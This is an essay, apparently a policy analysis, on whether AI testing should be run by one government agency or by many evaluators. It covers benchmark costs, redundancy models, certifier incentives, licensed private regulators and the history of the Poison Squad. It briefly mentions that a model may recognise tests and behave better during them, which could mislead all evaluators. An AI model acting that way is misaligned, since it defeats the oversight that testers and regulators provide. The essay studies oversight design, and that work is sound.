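# Testing AI systems through one government agency or through many evaluators

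## What a testing regime has to supply, and who can supply it

Testing an AI system means gathering evidence about what it can do, how it behaves and what harm it may cause. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, the developers either do this work themselves or largely decide who does. Governments are now considering whether developers should keep this control. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, lists the options in recent proposals: independent audits of particular uses, a market of private verifiers, one independent or semi-independent testing entity, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside the companies.

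AI testing regimes range from single-agency to distributed designs. In a single-agency design, one government body does most of the work of funding tests, setting methods, running the tests and judging the results. In a distributed design, several bodies, public or private, share or duplicate that work.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) briefly argues for a single agency. Its writers come from universities and from AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, and they draw lessons from industries that learned to test their products earlier. One lesson is that society has to invest in institutions. Their example is the "Poison Squad", volunteers on whom US government chemists tested food chemicals in experiments lasting several years. Without a single agency, they argue, the chemists "could not have had the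 resources or coordination capacities" for work of that length and scale. They add that such institutions also provide tools, shared infrastructure and standards, and they cite the US vehicle safety agency as another success.

The inference from that history to AI is weaker than the historical claim. Weidinger and colleagues call for investment in institutions for AI evaluation, but they do not propose that one agency should test all AI. They even describe evaluation in other fields as "distributed between different actors and skill sets". The Poison Squad therefore supports a single AI agency only if the need for one body carries over from food chemistry to AI models, and to every part of the job.

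A testing regime needs resources, coordination and standard methods. Resources are money, staff, computing power and access to the product. Coordination means getting many people to follow one plan for long enough, and making sure they don't all test for one danger while nobody tests for another. Standard methods are written procedures that let two testers measure the same thing and compare their results. A single agency can supply all of these, but so can other arrangements. A legislature can levy a fee on companies and pass the money to a dozen laboratories. Teams with different employers can follow a joint protocol, and anyone can easily copy a published test method. The Poison Squad may well have needed a single employer, but it is still an open question which parts of AI testing need one.

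### What testing an AI system involves

The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers give many models the same tasks and compare their scores, often using another AI model to do the grading. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, describes the steps in such an automated test: testers design a protocol, experiment with ways to draw out the model's full ability ("elicitation"), write the code, run it while tracking the results, and debug it. Elicitation matters because a model that fails a task with one prompt may succeed with a better prompt or extra software tools, so a careless tester can easily underrate it.

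In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the system's responses instead of following a fixed list of tasks. This flexibility makes results hard to reproduce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research, the outcome can depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Finding no problems therefore doesn't show that the risk is low.

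Other tests cover people and the system together. A human-uplift study measures how much a model helps someone carry out a task, such as a laboratory procedure that a bioterrorist would also need. Field-testing examines a system where people really use it, such as a hospital ward or an office. Such tests are scarce. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of human-AI interaction. Post-deployment monitoring gathers usage records, complaints and incident reports after a system is released. Drug regulators rely on this kind of monitoring to find side effects that no trial anticipated. In an audit, the auditor can use evidence from any of these sources to check a product or a company's practices against stated requirements and reach a judgement that others can rely on.

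Testing with benchmarks alone would be much cheaper, but it would miss too many failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

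General-purpose AI is also harder to test than most products. A medicine has a stated use, but people use language models for more purposes than a tester can list in advance. A model can give different answers to the same question. Some harms, such as an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, may develop only over months of conversation. A model may also change its behaviour when it detects an evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several countries, refers to work on this problem.

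AI models also change quickly. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, and they argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting the evaluator examined. Some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. This pace weakens the analogy with the Poison Squad, because a food preservative stays the same while chemists study it for years, whereas a language model would probably be replaced before an equally long study ended. Long studies could still teach something general, for instance about attachment to chatbots, and Weidinger and colleagues want more of them. But speed matters more here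 than it did in food chemistry, and the argument from long experiments does little to show which design is faster.

Resources are easier to put figures on. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford University, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees plus 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies waived their charges. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. Tests of AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps, add to the bill:

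- *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks.
- *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. On one programming benchmark the cost per task ran from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the software around it.
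- *EarlyEval* (2026) reports more than $2,200 for a single pass of one costly model through one benchmark.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) concludes that such costs put independent and academic benchmarking out of reach and favour private firms with capital. That seems right for a small university group that wants to test every new model several times, but the sums are small for a ministry, a large foundation or a mid-sized company. The cost of automated tests is therefore a reason to fund testing properly, but a rather weak reason to have only one testing body. The figures leave out studies with many human participants and tests that need secret information, where the case for pooling may be stronger.

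### Six functions

Testing AI systems makes people safer only if six tasks are done. The table lists these tasks, each assigned to a different body, for the example of a company that sells a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines.

| Function | What the work is | Who does it for the medicines chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Finding the money, staff and computing power | All companies that sell such chatbots, through a compulsory fee |
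| Writing the methods | Deciding what to measure, how, and what counts as a pass | A national standards institute |
| Running the tests | Putting the tasks to the system and recording what happens | A university pharmacy department |
| Judging the results | Deciding whether the evidence is good enough for the intended use | The medicines regulator |
| Checking the testers | Inspecting the testers' skill, independence and past work | An accreditation body |
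| Acting on a failure | Ordering a repair, a warning, a fine or a withdrawal | A court |

One agency could perform all six functions for the same chatbot. It could also keep the judging and hand over everything else, or write the methods and let others apply them. Even if each function could only be placed wholly inside or wholly outside the agency, there would be 64 arrangements, and 62 of them would be mixtures. Many of those would make no sense in practice, but "single" and "distributed" are still the ends of a range. An argument for giving one function to a central body therefore doesn't establish who should perform the other five.

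Kalkar and colleagues propose a scheme close to the distributed end, built around independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Legislators decide which uses need a check, and standards bodies write the requirements. A fund administrator collects compulsory fees from companies and chooses the IVO, which runs the tests. An oversight body reviews the IVO's work, while regulators and courts decide what follows from the findings. This division is meant to keep any institution from both making rules and checking compliance with them. The drawback is that many bodies have to cooperate, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of them do not yet exist.

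A pure single-agency design is worst at checking the testers, because an agency that does everything has only itself to inspect it. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a proposal for the European Union, would give this job to a separate group. The group would vet private evaluators and audit the tests that developers, private evaluators and the EU's own AI Office run.

Splitting the work has limits, however. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates developing a test, conducting it and interpreting the result, but warns that these tasks overlap. Whoever interprets a result may need to know in detail how the test was developed. Some tests can be developed only through repeated trials on the model itself, so their developers need as much access to it as the people who run them. Dividing those tasks between two organisations means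 sharing sensitive information with both.

An organisation chart can also mislead about who controls a test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, funding and access to the model. They examined documents from twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams with control over design but none over infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to sustain testing. Even so, a body that writes excellent methods can do little with them if the developer can withdraw access to the model or a sponsor can stop the funding.

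### Who can do the testing

Developers usually test their own systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 legal and policy provisions on evaluation and verification. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment, 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, and 30 make a national authority responsible. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gives developers the main responsibility because they know most about what they are building. It also notes that companies whose products use a model may have unique data on how it is used. But developers benefit from a good result, which is an obvious objection to having them test their own systems.

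Anyone outside the developer who tests a system, or examines the developer's evidence about it, is an evaluator. Evaluators differ mainly in who chooses them and who pays them:

- A hired firm works for the developer, which selects and pays it. This is the auditee-pays model. The firm may bring skills that the developer lacks, but it also wants the next contract.
- A publicly appointed private body gets its licence or its assignments from a public authority. IVOs belong here. The money may still come from industry, so long as the company under examination cannot pick its own examiner.
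- A government body answers to ministers or a legislature. The UK and US AI institutes are examples. Such a body can handle classified material and has no commercial tie to the developer.
- An academic or civil-society group chooses its own questions and usually wants to publish. It tends to be short of money and of access to unreleased models.

Thurnherr and colleagues choose evaluators according to the risk being tested. For a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, they would have government develop the test, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. For a test of cyber misuse that needs only ordinary access, they would have public bodies fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to develop tests too. They also worry that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if its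 budget shrank. This risk comes from concentrating resources in one place, which also made the Poison Squad possible.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic theory can identify conditions under which one body does better than many, for example when a test is expensive and everybody wants the same result, but it can't establish whether AI testing meets them. Histories of food, drug and vehicle regulation can show what an agency achieved and how. It is harder to show from them that no other arrangement would have achieved the same, which is the kind of claim made about the Poison Squad.

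Field trials come closest to showing cause and effect. A researcher changes one feature of a system, such as who pays the auditor, for a randomly chosen group of firms and compares them with the rest. A natural experiment uses a change caused by a new law or an accident. With either method, a finding about inspectors in one industry may not hold for people who test language models. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine regimes across industries. Such comparisons can show which kinds of risk tend to go with heavy public involvement, but a common arrangement may still be a bad one.

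The work of AI testing bodies since 2023 is the most direct evidence, but it covers only a few years and depends heavily on what developers agreed to. Laws and bills show what legislators chose, and surveys show what experts prefer. The laws from 2025 and 2026 are too recent to show much about how well their arrangements work.

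## Theory: shared costs, duplicate tests and who pays the tester

A published test method is a public good because one laboratory's use of it leaves no less for others, and its writers can't easily charge everyone who benefits. The writers bear the whole cost but get only part of the reward, so private supply tends to fall short of what society would pay for. Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this for AI benchmarks in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. In their model, a private producer gains only a fraction α of the social value of a valid benchmark and stops investing when that fraction no longer covers the cost of the next improvement.

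Suppose each new batch of test questions costs 15, and three successive batches are worth 80, 40 and 20 to society, so all three are worth producing. If α is a quarter, the producer's own returns are 20, 10 and 5, so it pays for only the first. The size of the shortfall depends on α, which Esposito and Zhang do not estimate. α is presumably low for a university that gives its benchmark away and higher for a company that sells its results.

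Benchmarks also lose validity over time. In the model, a score equals the system's true quality, plus a systematic bias, plus random noise divided by the benchmark's validity B. Halving B therefore quadruples the variance of the noise. B falls as AI systems improve, because a question separates the best systems only while its difficulty is close to what they can do. It also falls when questions leak into training data. AI systems reached superhuman scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within eighteen months of its release.

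Replacement questions have to come from experts who can still write hard ones, and their time is expensive. Esposito and Zhang use data from micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. Workers there earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The gap fits the claim that good tests become more expensive as models improve, though pay on one platform can't show how fast the cost is rising.

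These arguments make a good case for steady public funding but a much weaker one for a public laboratory. Esposito and Zhang recommend public or "quasi-public" investment with independent governance, and they reject a choice between fully public and fully private benchmarks. They would publish the procedures and keep the questions in current use secret. Secrecy complicates the public-goods argument, because the owner of a secret question bank can charge for access. It is also a reason to limit the number of testers who hold the questions, since each one is another possible source of a leak.

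### What an extra laboratory costs

Before a laboratory runs its first test, it has to pay for secure computers, software and skilled staff. If the total budget is 30 and each laboratory has a fixed cost of 8, a single laboratory has 22 left for testing. Three laboratories spend 24 on setting up and have 6 left between them. A fourth would raise the set-up cost to 32, more than the whole budget.

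The loss is this large only because the budget is small. With 300 to spend, one laboratory would have 292 left for testing and three would have 276 in total, a difference of about 5%. The loss also depends on every laboratory building everything for itself. Suppose 6 of the 8 pays for tools they can all share, such as testing software, and only 2 pays for things each laboratory needs separately.

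| Number of laboratories | Left for testing if each builds its own tools | Left for testing if they share tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |

A single agency avoids duplicate set-up costs, but a free software library would avoid most of them too. Secure facilities for classified work are harder to share, so this argument for a single agency is stronger for tests of biological or nuclear weapons knowledge than for tests of ordinary chatbot errors.

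### What an extra laboratory finds

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication often makes a system reliable. He opened with a flight on which the rudder was faulty and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. A commercial airliner, he wrote, is "a very redundant system". He applied the same argument to organisations. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints, he warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. If a sole testing agency misses a fault, there may be nobody else able to notice it.

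Suppose a tester finds a given fault with probability 0.6. If three such testers' errors are independent, all three miss the fault with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one finds it with probability 0.936. But if the three have the same blind spot, they find and miss the same faults. The probability then stays at 0.6, and the second and third testers add to the cost without finding more faults.

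Real testers fall somewhere between these two cases. Brooker (2023), an engineer, gives a formula for the same problem in computer servers. Spare servers protect a service against the failure of one machine, but if they are all in one data centre, the service can't be more reliable than the building. For testing, let D be the share of faults that current methods could reveal at all, and let a be the chance that one tester finds such a fault. The chance that at least one of n testers finds a fault is then D × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ).

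If D is 0.8 and a is 0.75, one tester finds 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of all faults. Three testers find 0.8 × (1 − 0.25³), or about 0.79. Adding more testers cannot raise this share above 0.8.

| Testers | Independent errors | One fault in five invisible to all | Same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Limit with many testers | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

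In the middle case, the second tester adds 15 percentage points and the third only about 4. A government in this case should probably pay for two testers and spend the rest on new methods.

There are several reasons to expect AI evaluators to make the same mistakes. According to Esposito and Zhang, a few laboratories and consortia produce most of the benchmarks used for serious comparisons, and very few experts can write the hardest questions. Leaked questions inflate a model's score for every tester who uses them. Many evaluators also depend on developers for jobs, funding or access. If a developer gives them all the same short testing period and restricted version of a model, they will all miss anything that takes more time or deeper access to find. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could mislead every evaluator.

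These reasons don't establish a value for D, but researchers could estimate it by hiding known faults in a model and having two evaluators search for them separately. If each evaluator finds 60% of the faults and their errors are independent, 36% of the faults will be found by both. That share would rise to 60% if their blind spots were fully shared, and to 45% in the middle case.

The word "redundancy" can also cover arrangements that provide no second check. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, a paper on military planning by Blanken and Lepore, distinguishes true redundancy from expanded capacity, portfolio diversification and mission overlap. Three institutes that divide a list of models among themselves have more capacity, but if one misses a fault, the other two will not catch it.

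### Free-riding and false alarms

In the calculations above, each tester has a fixed success rate, but people may work less hard if they know somebody else is checking too. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with a growing number of guards. The simulation examined three dangers described by the political scientist Scott Sagan: a shared error that defeats all the guards, shirking, and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. It supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

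Free-riding has to be fairly severe before it cancels the benefit of independent testers. Three testers do better than one careful tester with a success rate of 0.6 as long as each has a success rate above about 0.26. At 0.25 each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.58. The margin is smaller if their errors are correlated.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) adds the possibility that agencies disagree with the politicians they work for. In its game-theoretic model, a politician decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. Using several agencies can help a politician whose aims differ from theirs, but it helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the politician wants. Free-riding can also make several agencies less effective than one, and duplication may be unnecessary if the politician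 can take the job away from an agency that performs badly. Applied to AI, this suggests that a government gains less from a rival testing institute if it trusts the one it has than if it depends on evaluators with their own commercial or political aims.

Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, finds that overlapping agencies of different capacity can help voters hold politicians to account, even though the arrangement looks inefficient.

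More testers also raise more false alarms. Suppose each tester wrongly reports a fault in 10% of sound systems. If one report is enough to stop a release, three independent testers would stop 27% of sound systems. If two of the three had to agree, false alarms would fall to about 3%, but the chance of catching a real fault would drop from 0.936 to about 0.65, barely better than with one tester. The 0.936 figure is therefore useful only if somebody can check each report. Checking is easy for a prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions, because anyone with access to the model can try it again. It is much harder for a claim that a model would deceive its users in some rare situation, so several testers may still need one competent judge to check their reports.

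### Costs and blind spots together

A combined example shows how much depends on shared tools. Suppose each laboratory's method can't reveal 30% of faults, however long the testing lasts. Each unit of testing has a 10% chance of finding any given fault among the other 70%.

One laboratory with 22 units finds 0.7 × (1 − 0.9²²), or 63% of faults. Three laboratories that each build their own tools have 2 units each and together find only 35%, even if their blind spots are independent. If they share tools, they have 6 units each and together find 70%, provided their blind spots remain independent. But shared tools might give all three the same blind spot, in which case they find 59%, less than the single laboratory.

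The numbers are invented, but the same conflict arises in practice. Governments would like evaluators to share expensive tools, but not tools that would give them all the same blind spots, and sometimes a single piece of software is both expensive and a source of blind spots. Sharing secure computers is probably harmless, but it is riskier to share the questions, the prompts and the AI model that grades the answers.

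### Certifiers who depend on their clients

A hired certifier has to weigh future business against the risk of being caught passing a weak product. Suppose that passing one brings it extra business worth 2 million, and that being caught would cost it a licence worth 20 million. Leniency is then profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 10%. A certifier can drift towards leniency without any corrupt intent, because developers can stop hiring strict certifiers.

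AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to IVO schemes in which developers pay their own auditors. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay claims from its own capital, so it has a reason to assess the risk carefully. This should work well for ordinary losses. In a catastrophe larger than its capital, the insurer would bear only part of the damage, so it would have too little reason to prevent the rest.

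A certifier can also profit by revealing very little. Suppose competing products range evenly in worth from 0 to 100, and buyers can't tell them apart. A lone certifier offers every maker the same certificate, whatever the product is worth. If buyers assume that any uncertified product is worthless, a certified one sells for the average, 50, and the certifier can charge nearly 50. If it instead promised to publish each product's exact score, the makers of weak products would stay away. Its best fee would be 25, which only the better half would pay, so it would earn an average of 12.5 for each product on the market.

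The economist Alessandro Lizzeri analysed a lone certifier of this kind in 1999, and in his model competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything. Competition could still make certifiers lenient, depending on why developers want the certificate. A developer that needs to convince a sceptical hospital gains from a detailed report by a strict evaluator, but one that wants only the legal protection attached to a certificate gains nothing from detail and would prefer the easiest evaluator the law allows.

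### Agencies that depend on industry or fear blame

A public agency doesn't need to win clients, but companies can still influence it. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve those it is meant to check. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is a classic source for the idea. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, draws on this tradition and stresses that capture can happen without corruption. Regulators in a technical field tend to defer to the firms they oversee because the firms know more.

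Ball thinks AI companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. He worries more about groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A central regulator would give them all one place to press for restrictions. They might, for example, demand that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. This is a good argument against giving one agency wide powers over AI, but a much weaker one against an agency that only tests models for a few named dangers and publishes the results, because that agency could not grant what these groups want.

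Companies can also capture a tester by influencing its choice of tests. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company can spend money to increase the weight of questions on which its system does well. It gains more from doing so when the score matters more and when the test-writers are easier to influence. A single official benchmark would make the score very important. Having several benchmarks would reduce the gain from influencing any one of them, though each might be less well protected against influence.

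Private evaluators are open to similar pressure. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, argues that evaluation organisations sometimes have reasons to side with AI companies against regulation. It adds that they all rely on somebody to stop a dangerous system once a test has revealed the danger, although no rule requires this.

An agency with the power to block a product may also become too cautious, because journalists can interview the victims of a dangerous system it approved, while the people who would have benefited from a useful system it delayed may never know. Suppose a wrongful approval does 100 units of harm to society and a wrongful delay does 20. Approval is then better whenever the chance that the system is dangerous is below 20/120, or about 17%. If officials take the full blame for wrongful approvals but only a quarter of the blame for wrongful delays, they will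 approve a system only when that chance is below 5/105, or about 5%. They would hold back every system with a chance of danger between 5% and 17%, although society would be better off if they approved it.

AI agencies may not lean this way. Developers complain loudly about delay and governments worry about falling behind other countries, so agencies could be blamed just as heavily for waiting. Private bodies that would lose their licence after an accident also have reason to be cautious, and Ball lists "undue risk aversion" among the failings that could affect his own scheme.

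### Licensed private regulators

Some writers want to keep competition between private evaluators and have government guard against leniency. An early version of this proposal is *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) starts from two problems. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements for AI. Industry can write such requirements, but this often involves value judgments by people nobody elected.

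Under their proposal, government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes, and every company in the field has to hire one. Companies may choose a regulator for its cost and efficiency, but licensing is supposed to prevent regulators from competing over how well they protect the public. A regulator could work in several countries if each government licensed it, so a company could reach several markets through one regulator even if the governments had not agreed on common rules.

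The main economic argument for private regulators is that they could attract investment in testing. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable, and Hadfield and Clark want investors to have a similar reason to pay for better ways of checking it. They doubt that government engineers would have the incentives or support to invent such tools. The public-goods argument favors a single agency, because a private regulator that invents a good test has a commercial reason to keep it from its rivals. Competition might therefore produce more new methods but spread them less widely.

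Ball, whose affiliations included Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such laws, proposes a voluntary version. A public commission would license several private bodies. Developers that join one would undergo yearly audits and be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misuse their models. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

Ball has three objections to a central regulator besides lobbying: agencies are slow to adopt new technology, Congress often underfunds them even when both parties support their work, and companies would not trust a regulator with commercially sensitive information. As an example of underfunding, he cites the outdated computer systems at the US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. But compulsory fees could fund either a public or a private tester, and a commission that depends on Congress could run short of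 money too. Ball also concedes that the UK and US AI institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable staff, which weakens a common objection to public testing.

Both proposals face the objection that companies will shop for the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that government can measure results and suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that falls short. Ball would also have all of a private body's clients lose their legal protection if the body loses its licence. A careful company would then have reason to avoid a body known for lax checks, since another client's accident could expose the company to lawsuits. Ting's model supports the general idea that a credible threat to remove an agent can replace duplication.

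But the threat of revoking a licence has to be credible. If one private body certifies most of the leading developers, a government might well hesitate to revoke its licence, because all those developers would lose their protection at once. Hadfield and Clark name two cases in which oversight of private checkers failed: the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which faced no formal government supervision, and Boeing's 737 MAX, where the US aviation regulator lacked the money to supervise properly. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their scheme can't supply political will.

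Licensing regulators based on outcomes works best for harms that happen often, such as car accidents or fraudulent payments, because a government can count them and compare one regulator's clients with another's. It works less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator lets the yearly chance of a disaster rise from 1% to 3%. Its clients would still have an 86% chance of going five years without a disaster, compared with 95% under a careful regulator, so the government would learn very little from outcomes before a disaster happened.

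In Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example, a group of experts would decide whether a testing company's methods justify "high confidence" that attackers can't get dangerous help from a model. Judging the quality of those tests requires a central body with much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still need its own technical staff.

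The small number of leading developers is also a problem. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. If there were six developers and five regulators, most regulators would have a single client and could not afford to lose it. The market model therefore looks more promising for the thousands of companies that use AI in hiring or banking than for the few that build the most capable models.

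### Predictions that researchers can test

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The models lead to predictions that trials, histories and comparisons between industries can check:

- When set-up costs are large compared with the budget, splitting the money among several laboratories should reduce the amount of testing. Where laboratories share tools, the reduction should be much smaller.
- Without outside funding, private evaluators should spend more on tests they can sell than on methods that everybody can use.
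- A second evaluator with different methods and its own access to the model should find more new faults than one that repeats the first evaluator's protocol.
- Evaluators who know that others are testing the same system should put in less effort, unless somebody compares their results.
- Auditors should report more violations once a third party assigns and pays them, a prediction that researchers tested on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.
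- Certifiers should disclose more when demanding customers read their reports than when a certificate mainly brings legal protection.
- Agencies that can block a product should become slower after a well-publicised accident. Agencies that only publish test results should change less.
- Companies should move towards lenient private regulators where governments rarely revoke licences, and the movement should be strongest where harm is rare or takes years to appear.

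## Historical cases: food and drugs in the United States

At the start of the twentieth century, American manufacturers used borax, formaldehyde and other chemicals to preserve food, and no general federal law required them to show that the food was safe. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, tested these preservatives on volunteers, and a newspaper reporter named the volunteers the Poison Squad.

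Weidinger and colleagues use Wiley's experiments to argue that long, large tests need a single agency, but their chronology is wrong. They place his team at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and trace that agency to a 1938 law. Wiley began them in 1902 at the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, four years before Congress passed the first general food and drug law. He resigned in 1912, according to the FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*, and the National Library of Medicine dates a separate FDA to 1927.

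In 1902 the Bureau was mainly a research laboratory, with no general power over the food trade. Its experiments are therefore evidence for giving a public laboratory steady funding, which a government can do without putting that laboratory in charge of everyone else's tests.

### The Poison Squad

Congress authorised the Secretary of Agriculture to study preservatives and colourings and "determine their relation to digestion and to health". Accounts differ on when the study began. Wiley told a congressional committee that the borax trial ran from 1 October 1902 to the following July. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *Dr. Harvey “Old Borax” Wiley and His Poison Squad* gives November, and *The Poison Squad Revisited* (Junod, 2002) gives 20 December.

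Wiley (1908) reported in *Influence of Preservatives and Other Substances Added to Foods upon Health* that about sixty men took part over five years, usually in groups of twelve. Most were government employees in their twenties, and a surgeon checked that they were healthy. They pledged to eat only what the Bureau served, to keep regular hours and to hand over all their urine and faeces for analysis. They also signed a release in case they came to harm. Wiley caught three men breaking the pledge.

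In *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law*, Wiley (1929) reprints his testimony on the method. Each man first ate plain food for about ten days, while the chemists adjusted his portions until his weight held steady. He then ate the same food with a preservative in it, usually for about twenty days, followed by ten more days on plain food to see whether any symptoms went away. Throughout, the chemists compared what each man ate with what he excreted. A man in balance excretes as much nitrogen as he takes in, so a shift would suggest that the preservative was disturbing his digestion or breaking down tissue. Anyone who became clearly ill stopped taking the preservative.

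The team tested seven groups of substances: borax and boric acid, salicylic acid, sulphites, benzoates, formaldehyde, copper sulphate and saltpetre. The borax trial showed the clearest relation between dose and effect.

| Daily dose, measured as boric acid | What Wiley reported |
|---|---|
| 0.5 g | Some mild ill effects over 50 days; too much to take regularly, but little danger for a limited time |
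| 1 to 2 g | Headache, stomach trouble and loss of appetite in many cases, some of which influenza might explain |
| 3 g | Most men could keep working for a while, though they commonly felt unwell |
| 4 to 5 g | Most men lost their appetite and could not work |

Wiley judged salicylic acid harmful, but less so than its reputation suggested. He reported that sulphites reduced the number of blood cells and that benzoate caused nausea, headache and weight loss. He concluded that formaldehyde was "never justifiable" in food. It was especially dangerous in milk, because it stopped the milk from turning sour while many harmful bacteria kept multiplying.

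By modern standards the evidence was weak. Wiley compared each man with himself at an earlier date, so a passing infection could look like an effect of the preservative. In the first year six men rested on plain food while the other six ate borax, but the Bureau didn't measure the resting men's food or collect samples from them, so they could not serve as a proper comparison group. The men also knew the purpose of the experiment, which may have made them more likely to notice a headache. Junod adds that no animal studies preceded the experiment and that no ethics board reviewed the plan.

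The German scientist Oscar Liebreich attacked the borax results at the time. *Annotations* (1906), a column in the British journal *The Hospital*, summarises his objections that the average weight loss was small enough to be due to chance and that the men said they felt better at the end than at the start. Wiley's own summary raises a similar doubt. *The Effect of Preservatives on Metabolism* (Wiley, 1905) calls the effect on nitrogen too small for definite conclusions, yet describes borax's general effect on health as "decidedly unfavorable".

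Part of the explanation is a rule he stated openly. The Bureau resolved every doubtful question in the consumer's favour, reasoning that a manufacturer could appeal to the courts and a consumer could not. He also argued that if healthy young men fell ill, children and old people would suffer more. That inference is reasonable when a test finds harm, but a test that finds no harm in healthy young men is little evidence that other people would be safe.

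The cost is hard to establish. The Daily Meal's *The Poison Squad* puts the money from Congress at $5,000, which presumably left out most of the wages of the twenty to twenty-five people who worked on the borax and benzoate trials. The Department already had chemists, laboratories and a supply of volunteers, which supports Weidinger and colleagues, because a small grant goes further in an existing institution. Wiley's testimony also contains an example of economies of scale. He said that since all the men ate the same food, one analysis of it would do for a hundred men as well as for six, although each man's excretions needed separate work. But these savings came from running one experiment in one kitchen, so a university with the same grant and staff could have made them too.

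### The Referee Board

Within a few years there was something close to a test of that last point. After the 1906 Act, manufacturers of benzoate and of foods preserved with it protested against the Bureau's findings. President Theodore Roosevelt responded in 1908 with a board of five outside scientists. Its chairman was Ira Remsen, a chemist and the president of Johns Hopkins University, who described the Board's origins in *The United States Referee Board*, published in Scientific American. The Secretary of Agriculture would send the Board questions on which eminent authorities seriously disagreed. The Board would design its own experiments at public expense, and the Department would decide what to do with the answers. Roosevelt wanted the Board's opinion to be final.

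Three members of the Board ran parallel benzoate trials on six men in New Haven, four in New York and six in Chicago. The doses given here come from Reed (1909), *Review of Referee Board on Benzoate of Soda*, a hostile account by a physician. The men took 0.3 grams a day for several weeks. The New Haven group then went about a week without benzoate before spending a week each on 0.6, 1, 2 and 4 grams. The other groups followed much the same plan.

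The National Association for the Promotion of Public Health's *Food Preservation* (1909), a pamphlet that favoured benzoate, reprints the Board's conclusions that doses below half a gram a day were harmless and that doses up to 4 grams did not harm general health, though they slightly changed some bodily processes in ways the Board could not interpret. In March 1909 the government announced that it would not object to benzoate in food if the label stated the amount.

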